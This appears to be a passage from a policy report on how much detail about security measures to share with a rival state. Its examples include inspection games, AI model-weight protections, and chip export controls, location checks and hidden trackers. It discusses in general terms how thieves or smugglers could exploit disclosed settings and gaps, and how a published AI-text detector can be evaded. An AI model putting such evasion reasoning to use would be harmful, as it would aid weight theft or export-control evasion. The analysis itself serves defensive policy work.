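Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, tried to work out when the principle holds outside cryptography. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire's answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

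| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Reading out a published export rule is a public domain case because it changes little for anyone. Anyone may read the code of open source software, and its supporters expect readers to find and fix its flaws. An army that published the location of its land mines would help its enemies and learn almost nothing in return. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use this example in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when they summarise Swire. Information sharing is the difficult case because a warning about a weakness may help burglars as much as banks.

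Secrecy helps less when attackers can try repeatedly. A hidden trap works best against the first intruder, and much less well once intruders can probe the defences and learn from each failure. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire explained that secrecy is weak in much of computer security because attackers try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Firewalls and mass-market software both face such attacks.

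Secrecy helps some AI safeguards much more than others. Anyone with an account can send a model thousands of requests and see which ones it refuses, so a developer can't expect the rules behind the refusals to stay secret for long. A front company that fails a customer check can apply again under a new name, but that takes time and money and may alert the seller. Someone trying to steal model weights may get only one chance, so secrecy is more useful there.

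Secrecy also lasts longer when attackers get no feedback. In Swire's model, secrecy helps greatly with surveillance, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). People who don't know they are being watched have no reason to change what they do.

Swire concludes that disclosure tends to help attackers more than defenders in a military setting, where defenders can recognise each other and commanders can order improvements. It helps defenders more when many outsiders need the information, it can't be sent only to the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. Customer checks fit this second case better than protecting a single laboratory does, because many cloud companies in many countries would have to adopt them.

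Some security specialists disliked the model. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, said it was wrong to treat computer and physical security as the same kind of problem. He argued that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not notice when their computer has been hacked. Swire replied that some physical defences also face repeated attacks by people who learn and share what they know. Swire seems right about the general model, but Aitel's point matters for AI. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may go on trusting a secret defence that has already failed.

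Another critic, David Byrden, objected in a letter that supporters of disclosure had never wanted to reveal every detail (Farber 2004, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*). Swire agreed that passwords and similar secrets should stay secret. Both sides therefore accepted that people could publish a design while keeping a small part secret, like the key to a cipher.

### Random inspections

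Swire's model ranks effects as high or low, without numbers. It also gives only a small role to deterrence, which is the main reason a government might want a rival to know about a safeguard. Arms control researchers had already studied deterrence using a branch of mathematics called inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following a rule it would benefit from breaking.

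*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) is an early analysis of an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, added that the inspector can announce in advance how likely an inspection is. The other party has promised to obey, so it cannot openly threaten to cheat. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in their survey *Inspection Games*, call announcing the odds first "leadership" and find that it suits inspection problems naturally.

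von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proved why the announcement helps. Without it, an inspector who expected the other party to obey would save the effort of inspecting, and the other party would then cheat. In the solution to that game, both sides act unpredictably and some violations happen. If the inspector instead commits publicly to the same rate of inspection, the other party gains nothing by cheating and obeys as long as inspections remain. The inspector ends up better off and the other party no worse off.

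A small example with invented numbers makes this clearer. Smugglers can use any of 10 routes, and each morning an inspector picks 3 at random to check. A smuggler gains 1 if the inspector misses the goods, loses 4 if the inspector finds them, and gets 0 by staying at home. If *p* is the chance of detection, the smuggler can expect

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*

This is negative once *p* is above 1/5, so a smuggler who expects a higher risk won't attempt the trip. The table also includes a weaker inspector who checks only one route a day.

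| Routes checked | What the smuggler believes or knows | Gain the smuggler expects | Does the smuggler try? | Chance that goods get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | The rate is 30%, which is true | −0.5 | No | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | The rate is 10%, which is false | +0.5 | Yes | 70% |
| 3 of 10 | Which routes are on today's list | +1 | Yes | 100% |
| 1 of 10 | The rate is 10%, which is true | +0.5 | Yes | 90% |
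| 1 of 10 | The rate is 30%, which is false | −0.5 | No | 0% |

The stronger inspector should announce its rate. If smugglers underestimate the rate, keeping quiet lets 70 per cent of attempts succeed, while an announcement they believe stops them from trying. In the earlier comparison of harm and benefit, this disclosure reduces harm, so it would be worth making even if the partner never adopted the measure.

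The day's list must stay secret, because anyone who has it can use another route. It works like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, and the inspector can replace it every morning. The 30 per cent rate is part of the method, which the enemy may know. The cloud company could repair its billing rule in the same way, by also examining a random share of smaller customers. If the share were large enough, the company could publish the policy without showing front companies how to avoid attention.

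The inspector should give every route the same chance of being inspected. The chances for the 10 routes must add up to 3, so raising one above 30 per cent pushes another below it, and a smuggler who knows the pattern will choose the route least likely to be inspected. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a similar game in which the inspector's only optimal strategy is to pick days uniformly at random.

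One way to spoil the result is to let the smuggler count inspections. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other party starts cheating as soon as the inspections run out. An inspector who has 3 inspections for 10 days and has used them all by the sixth day deters nobody for the rest of the period. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency and use a public randomisation device. If a new random draw each day decided whether to inspect, counting past inspections would not help the smuggler predict the next one.

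The inspector must also find the goods. If an inspector on the right route spots them only half the time, the risk of being caught is really 15 per cent, and smuggling becomes profitable again. A delegate could therefore safely announce how often inspectors check, but could do harm by explaining what they tend to miss.

The penalty matters just as much. A disposable front company may lose very little when a seller turns it away. If the loss were 0.5 instead of 4, the inspector would have to check 7 of the 10 routes to deter the company. Announcing an inspection rate is therefore likely to work better against an established company with a reputation and a bank account than against a shell company backed by a state.

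Finally, the smuggler has to believe the announcement. A weak inspector would also like to announce 30 per cent, so a rival has reason to doubt any inspector who announces it. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter on verifying treaties, assumes the announcement is credible. A government could support its claim with a record of past inspections, but the US-China arrangements of 2026 have no means of verifying such a record.

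Nuclear inspectors have long relied on deterrence, not just surprise. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) trace the aim of deterring violations "by the risk of early detection" to a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that inspectors tell the other party what their procedures are.

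### When checks are too weak to deter

The inspector who can check only one route has a harder choice, because announcing the 10 per cent inspection rate encourages smuggling and keeping it secret works only while smugglers overestimate it. They will probably learn the real rate if they can try often and talk to each other. A larger penalty is a better remedy. If smugglers lose more than 9 when caught, instead of 4, even a known 10 per cent rate deters them.

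Revealing where the inspector will be can also make sense. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that when patrols are few, the police should tell drivers where the patrols are, because at least nobody will speed on those roads. With many patrols or a high fine, secrecy is better because drivers will obey everywhere.

The earlier numbers give the same result if there are 10 smugglers and each can use only one route, different from the others'. With one secret inspection, all 10 smuggle. If the inspector names the route, one of them stops. With three secret inspections, nobody smuggles, but naming the three routes would let the other seven smuggle safely. Lazear's advice depends on the smugglers being unable to switch routes. A company buying AI chips can usually try another seller, so if the inspector named the sellers under inspection, the company would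 mostly buy from one that wasn't named.

A weak inspector can also concentrate checks on certain days. An inspector who can average one check a day could instead make three every third day and announce those days in advance. Smuggling would stop on a third of days, whereas a steady 10 per cent inspection rate would stop it on none. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that such crackdowns can be part of the best policing strategy, and found support for their theory in Belgian data on speeding. Crackdowns may work less well on smugglers, who may be able to wait for a day without checks, than on drivers, who usually have to travel that day.

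Whether an agency should disclose its enforcement plans also depends on how offenders respond to uncertainty. Calford and DeAngelo (2020), in *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, conclude from their theory that an agency trying to reduce crime should hide how it allocates its resources if criminals dislike uncertainty, and reveal it if they are drawn to uncertainty. A government rarely knows which is true of a foreign smuggling network, so it could instead publicise its successes without saying how often it succeeds. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, note that well-publicised arrests have reduced offending, though only for a time.

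### Secrecy and repair

The usual argument against secrecy is that it hides flaws from the people who would fix them. A small team may miss a weakness that an outsider would see at once, and attackers may find it anyway. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) studied when governments should publish information that terrorists might use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the answer depends on whether terrorists probably know the information already and whether the government can use openness to find and repair more weaknesses.

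This argument is weaker in talks between two rivals. When a company publishes its code, some friendly readers will report the flaws they find. A rival who hears about an American safeguard in a closed meeting may spot a flaw and keep quiet. The Americans would then take on the risks of disclosure but get little of the expert criticism that is supposed to justify it. They would do better to ask friendly experts to look for flaws before the meeting.

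Finding a flaw also does little good if nobody can fix it quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that software companies can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users over the internet. They contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only completely effective remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal.

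Human habits can be even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and deal with false alarms.

Shevlane and Dafoe use such cases to argue that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. In 2019, some critics of GPT-2's staged release compared it with the disclosure of software flaws, which are often published after about a month. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that delay was futile. But the comparison assumes that defenders can use what they learn to fix the problem, and for many misuses of AI there may be no good fix.

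Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, as well as whether a solution exists and how hard it would be to spread. Large technology companies often have to build the defences, and they employ enough researchers to discover many results themselves. Publishing may therefore help a less capable attacker more than it helps the company.

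Publishing how a detector works can help an attacker avoid it, which is the danger the bypass test is meant to identify. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news articles, found that articles that had already got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to give everyone free access to a detector.

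They think publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they call their analysis preliminary and did not measure how often attackers or defenders gained from real publications. They also leave out the other benefits of open science. Most of their argument concerns research that could be misused rather than descriptions of safeguards, but their points about repair apply to both.

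The comparison of harm and benefit set out earlier counts only what a disclosure adds to what the target would learn anyway. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's recommendations conflicts with this. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, and they reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. Delegates could make the same mistake if each assumed that a colleague would eventually reveal a detail, since all of them might then feel free to reveal it. The baseline for the comparison should therefore include what the target already knows or could find out alone, but not what other delegates might reveal.

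Some AI safeguards can also be repaired faster than others. A developer that offers structured access can change a faulty filter for every user at once. Describing how the filter works is less dangerous if the developer can replace it the next day. If a customs service has trained thousands of officers to look for certain signs of smuggling, it may need months to retrain them, and a smuggler who learned the signs could use that knowledge the whole time.

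## One measure, several levels of detail

Delegates have to judge each statement about an export control separately, because some details would help smugglers evade it. An American delegate could safely tell a Chinese counterpart that companies need a licence to export advanced chips to China, since anybody can read that in the regulations. But if the delegate named the shipment that customs officers plan to open tomorrow, a smuggler who heard about it would hold the shipment back.

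### Five levels

A description of a measure can go down through five levels of detail. The ordering is original and does not come from Guest and Williams or from Bucknall and colleagues. Customer checks at an imaginary cloud company give an example of each level:

1. Existence: the company checks who its large customers are.
2. Rule: customers above a certain size must name their owners.
3. Design: staff compare the owners with a government list of restricted companies and ask for supporting documents.
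4. Settings and selection: certain figures in an account prompt a closer look, and staff examine some groups of customers before others.
5. Gaps: staff know of some kinds of false customer that the check fails to catch.

Disclosure usually becomes more dangerous further down the list. A competent evader will guess that a check exists and can often read its rule, so disclosing either helps them little. Knowing the check's settings would help them avoid attention, and knowing about a gap would help them choose an attempt that is likely to succeed.

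An honest partner stops benefiting from more detail much sooner. A Chinese cloud company that wanted to copy the check would need the rule and probably the design, but it could choose its own settings. Hearing about the gaps might save it from repeating a mistake, but the American company could often help just as much by recommending a better design.

Some measures do not follow this order. A hidden measure may fail as soon as people know it exists, and revealing a gap may be harmless if the gap is too small for anyone to use. The levels indicate which statements are likely to be risky, but delegates still have to apply the bypass test to each statement.

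A number can belong to either the rule or the settings, depending on who needs to know it. Exporters cannot obey a legal limit on chip performance without knowing it, so the limit is part of the rule. Honest customers do not need to know how large a monthly bill prompts a closer look at their account, so that figure is a setting and the company can keep it secret.

### Standards for guarding model weights

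Experts have published a great deal about weight security, although Guest and Williams gave it as their example of a subject that may be too risky to describe in detail. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND released *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. Each is named for the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

| RAND security level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Attacker's budget, at most |
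|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest employee | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues also recommend measures for each level, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. They discuss 38 general kinds of attack but do not say which developers are exposed to each one. A thief would learn from the report which measures a careful company should take, but would still have to find out which of them a particular company has adopted.

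Other organisations have built on these levels. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to name the attackers their security should stop. The code lets them omit from published summaries of their safety plans any details that would weaken their safeguards if disclosed. The SL5 Task Force has worked on how a developer could reach level 5, which Nevo and colleagues thought impossible with the methods of 2024.

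American export law has moved the other way. The Biden administration created an export category for model weights in January 2025, as part of a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. The Commerce Department formally abolished the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American delegates who want to discuss protecting weights must therefore rely mostly on voluntary standards and on what companies do.

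Standards like RAND's are fairly safe to share because they describe outcomes. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols suit governments especially well when they specify outcomes rather than actions. For example, the standard "A developer should be able to keep out a criminal gang" gives a Chinese laboratory a goal without revealing how any American laboratory meets it.

Saying which level a named developer has reached is riskier than describing the standard itself, because it applies the standard to a real target. If an American official said that a company had reached level 3 but not level 4, Chinese intelligence would have reason to think that an ordinary operation might succeed.

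### What one developer has disclosed

Anthropic gave more detail than a standard does when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls and described a few of them. One requires two people to approve access to the model weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems.

The speed limit works because weight files are so large. The time a thief needs to copy them is

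time = size of the files / permitted speed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the files fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying them would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, and security staff would have that long to notice. Knowing about the limit wouldn't let a thief copy any faster, and might deter them, so Anthropic could announce the design with little risk. The exact speed and the amount of traffic that makes staff investigate would help a thief plan, and Anthropic kept such details private.

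Anthropic also admitted that the protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and were not meant to stop the most capable state programmes. Foreign intelligence services had probably assumed this already, though the admission may have made an attempt look more promising. A list of unrepaired faults would have been far more useful to them.

Bucknall and colleagues propose a division between shared standards and confidential defences, and these disclosures fit it. They also suggest research into how outsiders could confirm that a developer's security is adequate without access to the weights, citing nuclear inspections as a precedent. An inspector trusted by both sides could report only whether a developer meets the agreed standard. The rival would learn little from a pass, but would learn from a failure that the weights are poorly guarded. The two governments would therefore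 need to decide beforehand who hears about failures, and perhaps let the developer make repairs first.

The benefit of sharing weight-security standards with China may be modest, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. The standards would matter more for models that Chinese companies keep private, particularly any that could help criminals attack computer networks.

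### Chip limits and lawful adaptation

The main thresholds in a chip export control have to be public, since a court could hardly punish a seller for exceeding a secret limit.

In October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

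A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia made versions of its best chips with slower links.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed under the October 2022 rule? | Licence needed under the October 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
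| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

This was lawful adaptation rather than evasion. Nvidia changed its product so that the rule no longer applied and said so, whereas a smuggler makes the forbidden sale and hides it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the seller would be content for the regulator to see everything.

A company can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed many American researchers, on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the limit on link speed. Keeping the limit secret would not have helped, because Nvidia could not have obeyed a limit it didn't know. The Commerce Department instead dropped the link-speed condition when it rewrote the rule in October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit to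 enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

Repeating a published limit does little harm, but disclosing a planned one could help companies avoid it. If a delegate revealed that a chip would need a licence from next month, Chinese companies could legally stock up before then. The statement would fail the bypass test even though the government intended to publish the same limit a few weeks later.

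### The rule of November 2026

The current rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent rather than buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, therefore helped write a control aimed at Chinese companies while also leading the AI dialogue with China.

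The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in several other restricted countries, more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. Linked data centres count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there. These countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the text quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

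Companies are already considering how to adapt. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. It also recommends that companies comment on the limit and on how the government adds sites together. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Some comments will probably point out weaknesses in the rule, and anyone in Beijing will be able to read them. The government accepts this because companies that must follow a rule often see its problems first.

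Nvidia is less open about its own checks. The company now asks neoclouds, newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, for their customer lists before allocating them any chips. It has not published these requirements, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The neoclouds must know what to hand over, so the rule could not have stayed secret for long. They do not need to know what Nvidia looks for in the lists, and a delegate should not tell them or anyone else.

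Governments can also bargain over a rule without discussing how they enforce it. Domino Theory reported in May 2026 that American experts disagreed about whether the AI dialogue should lead to looser chip controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thought Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the controls under Biden, wanted to combine talks with tighter controls because he expected China to use the talks to extract concessions. Washington could discuss either policy with China by stating only which chips China may buy.

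### Published warning signs and hidden trackers

In May 2025, the Commerce Department published a list of warning signs that a chip buyer might be a front for somebody else. One was a customer with no record of buying advanced chips before the October 2022 controls. Another was a data centre that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it had ordered.

Smugglers can read the list and try to look respectable. But the honest sellers who need it are spread across many countries, and Swire's model favours disclosure in such cases. Publishing the list also makes it harder for a seller who ignored the warning signs to claim ignorance.

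Governments lose least by publishing signs that are expensive to fake. A front company can put up a convincing website in an afternoon, but it can't cheaply build a data centre with enough electricity for thousands of chips. Delegates can discuss the published list freely, but they should not disclose settings such as which signs investigators trust most or which combination prompts an inquiry.

Hidden trackers need secrecy from the start. In August 2025, Reuters, citing people with direct knowledge of the practice, reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were at high risk of illegal diversion to China. American investigators had used similar devices on other goods for decades.

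The rule that chips must not reach certain buyers was already public, and the basic design of a tracker is well known. The useful secret was that a shipment might contain one. Before the report, a delegate who said only that the trackers existed would have told smugglers to look for them.

The method still had some value after the report. Some smugglers were already suspicious, and court papers from that month quoted one alleged smuggler telling another to look carefully for a tracker. Smugglers also could not know which boxes contained one. Publicity may even have deterred a few of them, as announcing a rate of random inspection can. But an official who confirmed the practice to a Chinese delegation would remove the doubt left by a newspaper report based on unnamed sources. Which shipments are tracked should stay secret in any case.

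### Checking where a chip is

A location check tries to answer the same question as a hidden tracker, but its design can be public. The chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

300 × reply time in milliseconds / 2 = 150 × reply time

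Dividing by 2 accounts for the round trip. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip looks farther away than it is, never nearer.

Knowing this arithmetic does not help a smuggler make a chip answer sooner. The system must also check that the right chip is answering, which it can do with a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. Unlike most non-proliferation measures, a location check can therefore have a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and its makers can publish almost everything else.

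Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool does some of this. It estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has published a description of how the service works, including its use of cryptography to confirm that a chip is intact, and the software that customers install is open source. The tool began as an optional one for managing data centres, but Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. By then it already monitored more than 100,000 chips.

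If the code is open source, customers can also read it to see what it reports, whereas a promise from the manufacturer would probably not convince them. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is what the export rules mostly require, but not two data centres in the same city. This figure is also public, so a delegate could mention it without doing much harm, but should keep quiet about any fault that might make a chip in China appear to be somewhere else.

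The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 4 December it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and its last important holdout in the Senate had just given his approval (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

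The bill lists its possible methods publicly. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed audits at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and signals exchanged with a trusted server. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, the text also states that it does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

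Because the methods are public, people can argue about whether they would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

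Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the Act calls site audits "periodic", which would allow inspectors to come on predictable dates that a dishonest customer could prepare for. Rehman has no legal training and notes that the word does not rule out random visits. The objection is still sound, and the Commerce Department could meet it by choosing sites and dates at random. Nvidia could do the same for its site visits after delivery.

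### Both examples by level

The judgements below are this report's own. They apply to what a delegate might tell a rival government, and may be different for a fact that has since become public.

| Level of detail | Model weights | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Discussable, because any competent thief assumes that developers guard their weights. | Discussable for laws and location checks, which are public. Withheld for hidden trackers, because smugglers would look for them. |
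| Rule | Discussable for general standards, which say whom to stop but not how. Doubtful for the level a named developer has reached, because it suggests which attackers might succeed. | Discussable for published limits, because sellers must know them. Withheld for planned limits, because buyers could stock up. |
| Design | Discussable for methods that work on thieves who know them, such as a limit on outgoing data. Doubtful for one developer's full set of defences, because it could show where protection is thin. | Discussable for location checks, because knowing how they work does not make a signal faster. Doubtful for customer screening, because a front company could prepare for it. |
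| Settings and selection | Withheld, because alarm levels and access lists would help a thief plan, and a partner can choose its own. | Withheld, because a smuggler who knew which shipments or sites came next could avoid them. |
| Gaps | Withheld for specific faults, at least until the developer repairs them. Doubtful for broad limits, because they may encourage an attempt. | Discussable for the published 20-mile accuracy limit, which rarely helps a smuggler. Withheld for unpublished faults, because they would show which attempt might work. |

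## When proving a violation reveals how it was detected

When a government accuses another country of breaking a rule, the accused usually demands proof, and good proof often reveals how the accuser found out. Prosecutors face a similar problem with a hidden tracker, which stops being secret once they produce it in court.

### India's nuclear tests

India exploded its first nuclear device at Pokhran in 1974 and did not test again for 24 years. In late 1995, American analysts studying satellite photographs of the site saw what looked like preparations for another test. The Clinton administration feared an arms race between India and Pakistan, so in December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, went to the Indian government to object. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), the Indians asked why the United States thought they were about to test, and Wisner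 showed them satellite imagery in response.

Burr (2013), who edited declassified American documents on the episode for the National Security Archive, writes that Wisner showed a photograph to the principal secretary of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned that a test would "backfire". President Clinton then telephoned Rao, who said India would act responsibly. The State Department had wanted to avoid public statements, but the New York Times broke the story on 15 December, following a lead from an outside expert. India did not test.

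On 11 and 13 May 1998, a new Indian government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee exploded several nuclear devices at the same site. India had concealed its preparations, and American intelligence gave no warning. Pakistan held its own tests before the end of the month.

### What the photograph gave away

Clark thinks the 1995 disclosure gave India "an excellent understanding" of the signs American analysts looked for, which India then avoided showing. He relies mostly on newspaper reports, though. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report written for Congress three months after the tests, Best (1998) said only that the protest "may have" given the Indians insight into American methods.

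CIA director George Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report stayed classified, but he described his findings to journalists on 2 June 1998. He said that a country learns something about what to hide when it sees what others have been looking at, and that this had probably hurt the United States a little. He still defended using the evidence, because doing so had probably averted a test in 1995, but he added that a government doesn't have to reveal all the evidence it has.

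Jeremiah blamed Indian secrecy and American mistakes about equally. Vajpayee's party had promised in its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, but analysts assumed it would not risk the economic damage. Best adds that American satellites collected far more pictures than analysts could read, and that they photographed Pokhran regularly but not constantly. According to Burr, the pictures could have provided early warning if somebody had analysed them in time, which would mean that India's concealment was good but not complete.

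The success of the 1995 protest may also have misled the Americans. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) suggests that analysts who had seen India back down once may have expected it to do so again. Richelson also compares 1998 with 1974, when India's first test surprised American intelligence. The official review of the 1974 failure blamed the low priority given to India and poor communication between agencies, and Richelson finds the explanations for the two failures strikingly similar. The United States had apparently shown India no such photograph before 1974, so India could surprise it even when it had not first revealed its methods.

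The disclosure's effect is just as hard to judge. Richelson credits American pressure with India's retreat in 1995. Burr believes Rao had authorised the preparations but was never going to allow a test, partly because he had doubts about nuclear weapons. State Department analysts reached much the same view in January 1996, when they wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let scientists prepare for a test without allowing them to hold one. In December the photographs were, in one analyst's phrase, "clear as mud", so Wisner could not have known what Rao intended.

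The photograph therefore probably helped India hide its preparations, but the evidence does not show that the Americans would have seen the 1998 tests coming without it. The harm may also have been smaller than the embarrassment, because a warning might not have changed the outcome. When a journalist asked Jeremiah whether good intelligence could have prevented the tests, he said he did not think so.

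Clark and Jeremiah agree that after the protest, the Americans should have assumed that the method behind the evidence they had shown was now less reliable, and looked for other signs. Any government that reveals its evidence should do the same.

### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson named this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They argue that states often want to reveal that another state has broken international rules but hold back because doing so would expose the sources and methods behind the evidence.

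*Secrets in Global Governance*, a later book by Carnegie and Carson, divides the problem into an "incrimination benefit", which is what a state gains by exposing a violator, and an "adaptation cost", which is the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour in response. The dilemma arises only when both are present. A state with nothing to gain can keep quiet, and a state can publish freely if its targets would adapt anyway or cannot adapt. A country might learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear site but lack the money to move the work underground.

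Violators can adapt quickly to a disclosure. In the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders had time to go back and scatter the evidence. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles and won strong support at home and abroad. The following March, the CIA's director wrote that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Kennedy's decision to publish the photographs still looks right, given how dangerous the missiles were.

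Carnegie and Carson see two problems with publishing an accusation but leaving out the sensitive details. First, investigators often need those details to check the claim or gather more evidence. Second, the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so without the details other governments may suspect it of manipulating them. Showing the full evidence only to close allies avoids making it public but persuades too few governments. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

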